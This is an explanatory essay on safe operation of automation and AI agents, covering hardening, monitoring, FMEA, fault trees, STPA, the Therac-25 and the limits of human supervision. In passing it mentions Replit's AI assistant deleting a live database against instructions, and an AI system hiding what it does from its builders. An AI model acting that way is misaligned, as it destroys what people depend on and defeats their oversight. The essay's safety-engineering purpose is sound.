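# Running automated systems safely: finding risks, hardening the environment and monitoring behaviour in practice

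## What it takes to run automation safely in a live system

In computing, automation is software that operates other software. It creates accounts, installs updates, steers traffic around broken machines and places orders on stock exchanges. More recently, it has come to include AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and reading the results. Companies now let these agents change live systems directly. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, calls automation "a force multiplier, not a panacea". A program applies a procedure to ten thousand machines in the same way every time, whether the procedure is good or bad. Methods for running automation safely have developed since 1949, mostly in response to particular accidents.

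Having a person approve each step is the obvious safeguard, but it is often impractical. When the main copy of Google's advertising database went down, engineers needed 30 to 90 minutes to switch to a standby by hand. A planned move to shared machines meant they had to expect several such switches a week, and the service's reliability target left less than 30 seconds for each. No manual procedure could be that fast, so the team wrote a program that finished the switch within 30 seconds in 95% of cases.

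### What changes when a system goes live

An operational system is one in live use, whose errors affect real customers, money, equipment or patients. A prototype may run the same code, but its actions have different consequences.

In a live system, an automated action takes effect at once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate AI tools that help a person from those that replace one. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before using it and so catches many of the errors, but nobody does this for an unattended workflow. The researchers write that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable running alone.

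Many actions also cannot be undone, such as transferring money, sending an email or erasing a disk. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026), a manual page from Amazon's cloud computing business, states that after a storage volume (a virtual disk that customers rent) is deleted, its data is gone unless the customer had already made a copy or switched on a retention feature.

A prototype can't show how its failure would affect other systems, because none depend on it yet. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Google, 2020) explains in its chapter on resilience that in a live system, the failure of one component can spread to everything that depends on it, and programs that keep retrying a failed request can make an overload worse.

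Some of Google's essential systems began as quick prototypes that nobody designed to last. Live systems also change constantly. Google counted over a thousand separate changes a day to the systems that its cluster-installation automation touched. The automation grew less accurate as those systems changed, and it took a while before anyone felt the drop in speed.

Better AI models have so far helped with this less than one might hope. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets of tests. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but reliability rose only a little. They measured reliability by things like whether an agent gets the same result twice and whether it still does well when the request is rephrased.

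### A storage-cleaning agent

A hypothetical company rents several thousand storage volumes and pays for each one whether or not anyone uses it. It sets up an AI agent to run every night and delete any volume that has been unattached to a machine for 32 days. Nobody approves the individual deletions. Most of the volumes are rubbish from old tests, but one holds the records behind the quarterly accounts, and the finance team attaches it to a machine only four times a year.

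The company is invented, but the task is real. In November 2025 AWS introduced a feature that finds volumes unattached for 32 days or more and deletes them on a daily, weekly or monthly schedule, without using a language model to make decisions. It checks each volume against the customer's criteria, takes a snapshot (a copy) before deleting it, and lets the customer reverse the deletion. AWS also advises customers to start with development and test systems and widen the rule later. The invented company's agent doesn't have any of these safeguards yet.

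### Hazards, failures and accidents

People use these words loosely, which causes trouble. An accident is an event in which harm occurs. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method, uses "loss" instead, since some industries say "mishap" or "adverse event". It defines a loss as anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths, damage, a leaked secret or a failed mission.

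A hazard precedes a loss. It is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even on a day when the wind carries the gas out to sea. Hazards are worth separating from losses because designers can work on preventing the release, even though they can't control the wind. In the storage example, the hazard is that the agent can delete the only copy of data the company still needs. How often the finance team uses its volume is an outside condition, like the wind.

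A failure is different again, and means that a component stops doing what its designers specified. Accidents can happen without any failure, so reliable parts do not guarantee a safe whole. Leveson and Thomas collect cases of this. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that software could cut the engines. The sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars while they were being carried on ferries, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

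Every device on those ferries worked as designed. The storage agent would also be working as designed on the night it deleted the accounts, because the volume that held them had been unattached for 32 days and the rule was to delete such volumes.

### Four tasks, each with a hole in it

Keeping automation safe means identifying the risks, hardening the environment it runs in, observing what it does, and checking that the safeguards still work.

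Identifying risks produces a risk inventory, a maintained list of the ways the system can cause harm, each with its causes, its safeguards and a person who owns it. Engineers commonly rank the entries by probability times severity. Rabanser and colleagues build their safety score this way:

safety = 1 − (probability of breaking a rule × average severity when that happens)

Severity runs from 0.25 for minor harm to 1 for the worst. The formula is handy, but it can give very different risks the same score. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of its tasks, always with minor harm, scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks, always with the worst harm. The company with the storage bill could tolerate occasional small errors for years but might not survive losing one ledger. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would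 hide rare disasters.

The inventory can't include risks that nobody thought of. Leveson and Thomas argue that software has made systems too complex for analysts to foresee everything by tracing chains of events. Hardening means removing access, connections and functions that the automation doesn't need, and enforcing limits that the automation can't change. This also limits errors that no one listed. The central rule is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions that the present task requires. The *least privilege* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers both users and processes acting on their behalf, so it includes the agent. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues add in *Design for Least Privilege* that permission to delete data needs stricter handling than permission to read it. For example, the agent could have permission to list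 every volume in the company but delete only those in the test account.

Hardening reduces the blast radius, which is everything that a single error or compromised component can damage. Google compares the method to a ship's compartments, which keep one leak from sinking the whole vessel. Written instructions to an agent do not provide this kind of containment. Rabanser and colleagues cite the software company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

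But the agent must be able to delete some volumes to be useful, and it may delete the wrong ones, so people need to observe what it does. Monitoring means measuring chosen signals, such as deletions per night, and comparing them with an expected range. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines an alert as a notification meant for a human to read. Observability is broader, and refers to how well people can work out a system's internal state from the data it emits. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies tools for producing such data, describes it as being able to ask new questions about a system without knowing its inner workings. Monitoring would show that the agent deleted 400 volumes on Tuesday when it normally deletes 20, but finding out why it chose the finance volume requires a record of what it read and did beforehand.

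Observation also has two gaps. A deletion is over before anyone reads the alert, and a wrong action can look normal. Google warns of web requests that return a success code with the wrong content. Similarly, if the agent deleted 20 volumes as usual, but one of them was the finance volume, the storage system would report 20 successes and the nightly count would be normal.

The remaining task is to check the safeguards, because they can stop working without anyone noticing. For example, someone widens a permission during an emergency and forgets to narrow it again, or an alert goes to an employee who has left. Google recommends testing that operations a barrier should block actually fail. For the storage agent, the company could place a dummy volume outside the test account and try to delete it every week with the agent's own credentials. If the deletion succeeds, the barrier is no longer working.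 Such tests cover only the safeguards that someone has written down, so they depend on the inventory. Anything that surprises the operators in live use also belongs in the inventory.

Google's App Engine, a service that runs customers' code on Google's own machines, is an encouraging example of overlapping safeguards. The engineers removed risky functions from the programming languages it supported and audited what was left. They assumed that some of these defences would fail, so they added a layer that restricted what the code could do. They weren't fully satisfied with that layer either, so they added another around it that stopped any program making an unexpected request to the operating system and sent an urgent alert. Over the next five years the team caught a few people, who turned out to be security researchers, exploiting weaknesses in one of the language systems. The outer layers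 contained the exploits each time.

Calculations about layered safeguards are valid only if the layers fail independently, though. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a system for clearing smoke after a battery malfunction. When a battery malfunctioned in 2013, it also shut down the unit that powered the smoke-clearing system. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that people had assumed were independent. The company would have the same problem if the storage agent's monitor kept its records on a volume that the agent could delete.

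### Preventing, detecting, containing, recovering

People carry out the four tasks. The resulting safeguards act at different moments, and it helps to know when each one is meant to act.

Prevention keeps the hazard from arising. An agent without permission to touch the finance volume can't damage it, whatever the agent concludes. AWS provides a little prevention by default, since it won't delete a volume that is still attached to a machine. But an agent with permission to detach volumes can detach the volume first and then delete it, which is a good reason to withhold that permission.

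When prevention fails, detection reveals the problem and containment limits the damage in the meantime. One form of containment Google suggests is a change budget, which lets the automation make a set number of changes by itself before a human must decide whether to grant it more. A budget of 25 deletions a night would stop a faulty rule after 25 volumes, when it could otherwise delete thousands by morning.

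How fully a deletion can be undone depends on the technical details of the recovery method. A snapshot restores the data as it stood when the copy was made, so anything written later is lost. When AWS's clean-up feature restores a deleted volume from a snapshot, the new volume has a new identifier, and any program that looks for the old one will presumably need correcting. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced a way to recover the deleted volume itself, with its permissions and labels and no gap in the data, provided that the customer had set a retention period and it hasn't run out. A 30-day period could easily expire before a finance team that checks its volume every 90 days notices the deletion.

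Recovery can also do harm. In *Design for Recovery*, Joyner, McCune and colleagues point out that returning to an older version of a program, the standard fix for an unstable release, may reopen a security hole that the newer version had closed. They also expect that humans will eventually have to step in, however resilient the system is.

### Mundane failure

A mundane failure is an ordinary fault in set-up, release, permissions or data, with no attacker and no machine pursuing an aim of its own. In an example from Google, engineers had set up a large database cluster, holding several petabytes (millions of gigabytes), to leave the first of each machine's 12 disks unused because this made it respond faster. A year later, an automated system wiped the whole cluster almost at once, because it assumed that a machine with an unused first disk had no storage configured and was safe to wipe. Google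 had live copies elsewhere and lost no data permanently. The storage agent makes a similar mistake when it assumes that nobody wants an unattached volume.

Two other kinds of trouble get more attention. In an attack, a person looks for a way in and adapts when a defence holds. An AI system can also work against the people who built it, for example by hiding what it does. Both involve an opponent that can respond to defences, unlike a fault such as a misread disk.

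Many safeguards work whether damage is deliberate or accidental. Barrett and colleagues ask engineers to imagine the damage they could do if they wanted to cause harm, and then the worst mistake they could make with good intentions. The answers overlap heavily because both depend on what the person's access allows, but the overlap isn't complete. If the list of who may use a system fails to load, designers who care most about keeping the service running let everybody in, while those who care most about attackers lock everybody out. Google says that these two aims conflict, and that each organisation has to set a minimum level of security that it won't give up. The choice is easy for an agent that deletes things, which should stop, but not for a hospital's patient records.

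The claim to test against the record is that mundane failures can do as much damage as attacks or as machines acting against their makers. This claim is only about the size of the damage. A missed setting may still be easier to stop than a determined intruder, and the dramatic dangers may still be real. Possible evidence includes the botched software release that nearly destroyed the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, and the routine updates that took down large parts of the internet between 2024 and 2026. The claim would be wrong if the worst losses turned out to need an adversary, human or machine.

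## From 1949: Listing what can go wrong before a system runs

Engineers were listing possible failures well before software ran anything important. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the oldest of their methods still in wide use. An analyst takes each part of a design, asks how it could fail, and follows the consequences up through the system.

IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, an overview from the professional body for electrical engineers, credits the US military with inventing the method and dates the written procedure to 1949. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide for defence work, instead credits NASA, which did not exist until 1958. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, keeps the 1949 date but finds that authors differ on both the year and the inventor. NASA was at least an early user, and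 its *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave the Apollo programme a way to find the hardware that most endangered the crew.

### One part at a time

In 1993 most analysts followed a military standard, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The analyst first defines the system and what counts as a failure, then draws diagrams of which parts depend on which. The analyst then asks whether each part could start too early, fail to start when it should, work only now and then, fail to stop, lose its output, or produce a poor one.

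For each failure, the analyst records the effect on the part, on the assembly it belongs to and on the whole system. The analyst then assigns a severity category based on the worst possible outcome, from catastrophic (a death, or the loss of an aircraft or ship) through critical and marginal to minor. The analyst also records how an operator would notice the failure, what backup exists and what design change would help. The analysis ends with a list of single failure points, which are items whose failure alone would make the whole system fail, and a written reason for keeping each one.

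Analysts treat each failure as the only one in the system unless nobody could detect it. An undetectable failure may persist until another occurs, so the standard requires analysts to look for a second failure that would be disastrous in combination with the first.

The standard does not apply to software. Its foreword acknowledges that FMEAs had often done little to improve designs, because teams did them late and without much contact with the designers.

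### The trouble with multiplying scores

Many companies rank the entries with a risk priority number. The analyst scores severity, occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detection (how likely it is to slip past the checks), usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three. Here are two rows for the hypothetical company with the storage-cleaning agent:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
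|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot service | Writes an unreadable copy | Nobody can restore a ledger deleted in error | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Nightly scheduler | Skips a run | The company pays another day's rent on unused volumes | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

The company would fix the scheduler first, to save a day's rent, and leave the accounts for later.

The scores are ordinal, which means they only give an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad, and losing the ledger could easily cost a hundred thousand times as much as a skipped run. Multiplying the scores treats them as amounts. If the company had labelled its worst severity 20 and left the other labels alone, the order of severities would be the same, but the snapshot row would score 120 and move to the top. A ranking that depends on the choice of labels is a poor guide to the risks. Going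 from 1 to 2 on any scale also doubles the product, while going from 9 to 10 raises it by only a ninth.

The simplest remedy is to put severity first. The Department of Defense told analysts to deal with catastrophic and critical failures first, however rare. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses four similar severity levels to decide which findings about an AI agent a person should look at. Another option is a criticality matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and probability on the other, which puts rare disasters and frequent nuisances in different corners.

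Where records of real failures exist, analysts can multiply real quantities:

criticality = failure rate × share of failures that take this form × chance that this form causes the stated harm × hours of operation

Suppose a valve fails ten times in a million hours, sticks open in 30% of those failures, and causes serious damage in one in ten of the cases where it sticks open. The expected number of cases of serious damage over 1,000 hours is then 0.0003, which an engineer can compare with the figure for a pump. The guide from the Reliability Analysis Center warns that people often fill in such numbers by judgement, in which case they only indicate relative severity.

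Carmakers changed their approach in 2019, when a joint handbook from the American and German industry associations replaced the product of the scores with a table that rates each combination of scores as high, medium or low priority. The table gives most weight to severity. Barsalou called these the biggest changes in decades, but Richard Harpster, replying to his article, thought the German method behind the handbook was flawed.

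### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down to its causes, whereas FMEA starts from the parts and works up. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree method in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and its immediate causes below it, joined by a gate. Under an AND gate all the causes must occur together, and under an OR gate any one is enough. The analyst repeats this for each cause until every branch ends in a basic event, usually one with a known probability.

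For the storage company, with invented probabilities for one year:

- The company permanently loses its ledger (AND)
  - The volume disappears (OR)
    - The agent's rule selects it: 0.02
    - An engineer deletes it by mistake: 0.01
  - No usable copy exists (OR)
    - The last snapshot is unreadable: 0.01
    - The retention period has run out: 0.04

For an OR gate, it is easiest to work out the chance that nothing happens and subtract it from 1:

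volume disappears = 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298

no usable copy = 1 − (0.99 × 0.96) = 0.0496

For the AND gate at the top, the two results multiply:

permanent loss = 0.0298 × 0.0496 ≈ 0.0015

That is roughly one chance in 680 each year. Even without the numbers, the tree shows that no single basic event can destroy the ledger, but any of four pairs can.

This arithmetic assumes that the basic events are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't make another more likely. If that assumption is wrong, it causes the largest error at an AND gate. For example, if the engineer's error is a script that erases the snapshots along with the volume, the true probability is about 0.011, roughly seven times the calculated figure.

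### HAZOP and its guide words

In the 1960s the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for chemical plants. A group of people who know the plant work through its drawings one section at a time, say a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, and state what each section is meant to do. Then they apply a fixed set of guide words to that intention: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. Teams often add early and late.

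"No flow" might mean a closed valve, and "reverse flow" might mean chemicals from the reactor are getting into the water supply. For each deviation that could really happen, the team records the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action needed.

The guide words help people think of failures beyond those they already have in mind, and they work on things other than pipes. The storage agent's intention is to delete volumes that nobody needs. "More" suggests that it deletes thousands in one night. "As well as" suggests that it also deletes the snapshots, "early" that it deletes a volume before the copy is complete, and "other than" leads directly to the ledger.

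A HAZOP team looks for deviations from the design's intention, so it can find problems even when no part has failed. But it generally assumes that the intention is sound. If the team had recorded the intention as "delete volumes unattached for 32 days", deleting the ledger would not have counted as a deviation.

### The Therac-25

All three methods were well established by March 1983, when Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) carried out a safety analysis of its new radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25. AECL installed eleven of the machines in the US and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

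The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The great danger in any machine of this kind is that the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong place.

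AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent unsafe operations, and separate circuits to monitor the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One programmer had written that software over several years, building on code begun in 1972 for an older machine, the Therac-6. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that it also contained routines from the Therac-20.

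The 1983 analysis was a fault tree. It assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It did include a box for "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and another for the wrong mode, at 4 × 10⁻⁹. It gave no justification for either number, and its assumptions suggest that both covered only hardware faults.

The best-documented accident happened in Tyler, Texas, on March 21, 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, since most treatments used X-rays, then went back and changed it to "e" for electron. She pressed Return through the remaining fields and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that indicated a large underdose. She pressed "P" to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had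 felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. He died five months later from an accident in which, according to later simulations, he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction, and another man died. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, repeated the steps with her until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will, which required typing quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him to type quickly.

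The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. Leveson and Turner explain that if the operator corrected the prescription at the wrong moment, one part of the program moved the turntable to the new position while another kept the beam settings for the old one. The software apparently did not check that the two matched. The dose detectors did not catch the error because the radiation saturated them and they gave a low reading.

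### Messages that operators learned to ignore

*The Operator Interface*, a companion piece to the investigation, makes it harder to blame the operator for pressing "P". Many error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual didn't explain the numbers. Most had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. Operators could clear a pause with one key, up to five times in a row. The operator in one of the accidents said she had learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

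AECL kept giving similar assurances. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, suspected a switch on the turntable, and redesigned it. The company then told hospitals that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, the staff checked whether her heating pad had caused them. Their physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement in safety, they had not believed the accelerator could be at fault.

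Canadian regulators had asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose error, which would have removed the option of pressing "P". AECL cut the number of retries from five to three.

In January 1987 the Yakima machine overdosed another patient because of a different bug. *Therac++*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, explains that the program added one to a counter at each set-up test and skipped the turntable check whenever the counter was zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th test and the program skipped the check. Tom's Hardware's *Notorious software bug was killing people 40 years ago* lists this patient among the dead, along with the two from Tyler.

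### What a list of parts would have missed

A part-by-part analysis of the Therac-25 would have had a row each for the turntable, its position switches, the magnets and the detectors. This kind of search can find faults, as when AECL examined the turntable after the Hamilton accident and discovered that a single broken connection could give the computer an ambiguous position.

But no switch or magnet had to break for the Tyler accidents to happen. The turntable was set for the corrected prescription and the magnets for the original one. The mismatch was the danger, and it doesn't belong in the row for either part. The interlocks that AECL left out wouldn't have had a row either, because a list of parts includes only those in the design.

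A careful FMEA ought to reveal, however, that the detectors saturate and give a low reading when the dose is enormous.

The same software error, triggered by typing, existed on the Therac-20 but went unnoticed for a while. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had seen that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using the machine, sometimes three times a week. The students' odd corrections at the keyboard were triggering the error, but separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, and nobody was hurt. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, so software that has run for years without harm in one machine may be dangerous in another.

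Some of this came from using the methods badly. A fault tree can include a software error, but AECL's analysts entered an unexplained number for it. After the accidents, the company did a second, more serious analysis, which used fault trees again and added an FMEA and an inspection of the code. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes how the analysts treated any combination of software faults as one event and did not count on the software to limit damage it had started. They still used a single failure rate, 10⁻⁴ an hour, for every kind of software error, which is like using one rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. Even so, they sensibly asked for ten hardware changes, including interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

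### Leveson's answer: STAMP and STPA

Leveson concluded that the older methods were wrong to treat an accident as a chain of failures, to be prevented by making each link less likely or putting a barrier between links. Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. In this model, an accident happens when nothing enforces a limit that the system needs, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Broken parts can cause this, but so can wrong requirements, missing information and managers who don't follow up complaints.

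System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method built on this model, begins with a list of losses and the hazards that can lead to them. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards and describing each as a state of the whole system. "Brake failure" is too narrow, because it is only one cause of a vehicle getting too close to something. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. For the Therac-25, one constraint would be that the beam must not turn on unless the turntable matches the selected treatment, which is roughly what the interlock that AECL removed had enforced.

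Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of which parts of the system give commands to which others, and what information comes back. It can include people and organisations. For the Therac-25, it would show hospitals sending reports of burns to AECL, and AECL telling other hospitals that it knew of no accidents. Leveson and Turner note that US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. None of this would appear in an FMEA of the machine, but it helps explain why there were six accidents rather than one or two.

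The analyst then takes each command on the diagram and asks about four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the storage agent's delete command:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent leaves customer records in place after the date by which the company must erase them |
| Giving it creates a hazard | The agent deletes the finance team's only ledger |
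| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a volume before the snapshot is complete |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The nightly run continues after an engineer has reported a wrong deletion |

The last step is to write causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might not have its intended effect. In the ledger's case, the agent's only evidence that anyone wants a volume is whether a machine is using it. The finance team attaches its volume about every 90 days, but the rule waits only 32 days. So the company needs either to give the agent better information, for instance by having each volume's owner confirm the deletion, or to make the agent wait longer than the longest gap between uses.

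An FMEA of the agent would probably contain rows for a crash, an expired password and a storage service that doesn't respond. It could easily leave out the deletion of the ledger, because the agent is working correctly when it deletes it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, makes the related point that dividing a system into functions doesn't help anyone find a function that is missing or unsafe as designed.

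### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons with FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, often involving software. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. They add that STPA took much less time and money.

These results would be impressive, and the blind tests are a good idea. But the claims come from the people who developed and teach the method, who don't say how many scenarios, hours or analysts were involved and refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. It would matter, for example, whether the STPA teams had more experience, or whether an engineer would act on the extra scenarios. Most methods could not live up to a claim as strong as "every scenario, in every comparison". The Therac-25 makes it plausible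 that STPA finds more in systems full of software, but it doesn't show how much more.

The older methods also do some things that STPA doesn't. A fault tree can help a company decide where to spend its money. In the storage example, halving the chance that the retention period runs out would cut the risk of permanent loss by about 40%, compared with only 10% for halving the chance of an unreadable snapshot. The company couldn't get these figures from a list of causal scenarios. Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumptions behind the older methods are true, or close enough, for the electromechanical equipment they were designed for.

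An FMEA is also easy to audit. An inspector can compare the parts list with the worksheet, see whether anything is missing, and read the reason for keeping each single failure point. A control structure is harder to check this way because two analysts may reasonably draw different ones. A company with trained staff and decades of worksheets would also have to pay to switch, even if STPA is cheaper once people know it.

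These calculated probabilities may be unreliable, though. According to Leveson and Thomas, the maker of the aircraft battery that disabled the smoke-clearing system in 2013 had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Leveson and Turner argue that such calculations tend to omit whatever is hard to quantify, such as the software at AECL, and that what they omit may matter more than everything they include.

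### What nobody thought of

Each of these methods produces a list of items that someone had to think of. Guide words and the four questions about commands make people think harder and more widely, but people still have to know that a finance team opens its ledger four times a year, or that an experienced operator will correct a typing mistake in under eight seconds. AECL said its software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but that figure turned out to be hours of use.

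Part of the remedy is to keep adding to the list after the system starts running. The first warning about the Therac-25 came in June 1985, when the physicist at the hospital in Marietta, Georgia, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out. Its engineers called back three days later and said this was impossible. Leveson and Turner think his call should have led to a full investigation, and that every company making dangerous equipment should log and follow up any such hint.

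The other part is to build protection that works against errors nobody has listed. By 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no longer expected to find every fault in the Therac-25's software. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that testing was unlikely to reveal every error that depended on an operator acting at a precise moment, so designers had to prevent the catastrophe even when the software failed. The changes to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that detected a dangerous level of radiation, whatever had caused it, and shut off the beam after a single pulse. The lesson spread less widely than one might expect. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, her 30-year retrospective, that software often controlled the hardware backups still in use.

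## 1983 to 2003: Operators, alarms and the limits of human supervision

In the year of AECL's first safety analysis, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating the easy parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder. She wrote about process plants and aircraft in which a computer did the routine work and a person stood by in case something went wrong. The Therac-25's operators were in much the same position.

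### The job that is left

Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable. Bainbridge replied that designers make errors too, and that these cause many operating problems. Designers who try to remove the operator still need a person to do the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator gets little support for them.

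One of these duties is taking over by hand, a skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. Someone who has watched an automatic controller for years may have become a novice again, unable to tell whether swings in the readings come from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy corrections. They take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

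Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, and they acquire it mostly by running the plant. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have their experience. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

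Operators struggle to watch for trouble, even though it seems easier than taking over from the system, because people can't keep their attention on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm therefore has to detect the trouble, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If a company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator will struggle to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is a little too strong, because people can often recognise a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one. A bank customer, for example, can tell that a balance of minus two million is wrong. But her point holds for errors that look reasonable, such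 as the storage agent's deletion of an idle volume, and it applies to people who now approve AI agents' actions.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping the process is cheap and simple. Only an automatic response is fast enough for failures that develop within seconds. If no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised on a simulator.

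She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to think for themselves when the instructions didn't cover a situation.

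She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, the controller lets in more water, and the level stays steady until the inlet is fully open. An alarm on the water level would come very late, so the automation should also report unusual movements, such as an inlet that keeps opening wider.

Bainbridge added that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get so little practice. Strauch, who had retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, judged in a 2017 paper also titled *Ironies of Automation* that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved. Strauch linked one aviation accident to a lack of practice in manual control. Airlines and nuclear plants use simulators and automatic alarms, so they did not ignore Bainbridge's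 concerns. But training costs money every year, and the failures it prepares operators for may not happen for decades.

### What the experiments measured

Bainbridge's claim about attention came from wartime research. British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes the resulting test, in which people watched a pointer move one step every second and reported when it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, and some people watched for two hours.

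*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly. A half-hour break restored it fully. Warning people that an aircraft was entering a danger zone, and that they should expect more signals, had no effect. A telephone message asking them to try harder helped. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes that improvement to the interruption, since urging people to pay attention did nothing.

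Bainbridge stated that effective watching becomes impossible after about half an hour, and a 10% drop is much less severe than that. But Mackworth's subjects had 36 signals an hour, while an operator might wait years for the alarm system to break, and people miss more when signals are rarer.

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these with a measure of sensitivity:

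d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of non-signals reported)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose someone at first reports 84% of signals and 2.3% of non-signals, so d′ is 1 − (−2) = 3. An hour later the same person reports 50% of signals and 0.13% of non-signals, so d′ is 0 − (−3), still 3. The person now misses 50% of signals instead of 16%, but can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

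Experiments since 1963 have found both effects. According to the 2025 review, people may also stop looking for a while, which would be hard to distinguish from a mixture of the two. The remedy depends on the cause. More frequent signals might help someone who has become too cautious, but Bainbridge warned that staging extra computer failures would destroy operators' trust in the system. Airport X-ray screening avoids this problem by inserting images of weapons and then telling the screener that they were tests.

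Grier and colleagues (2003) found that keeping watch produced high workload and stress, and concluded that it takes effort and is not mindless.

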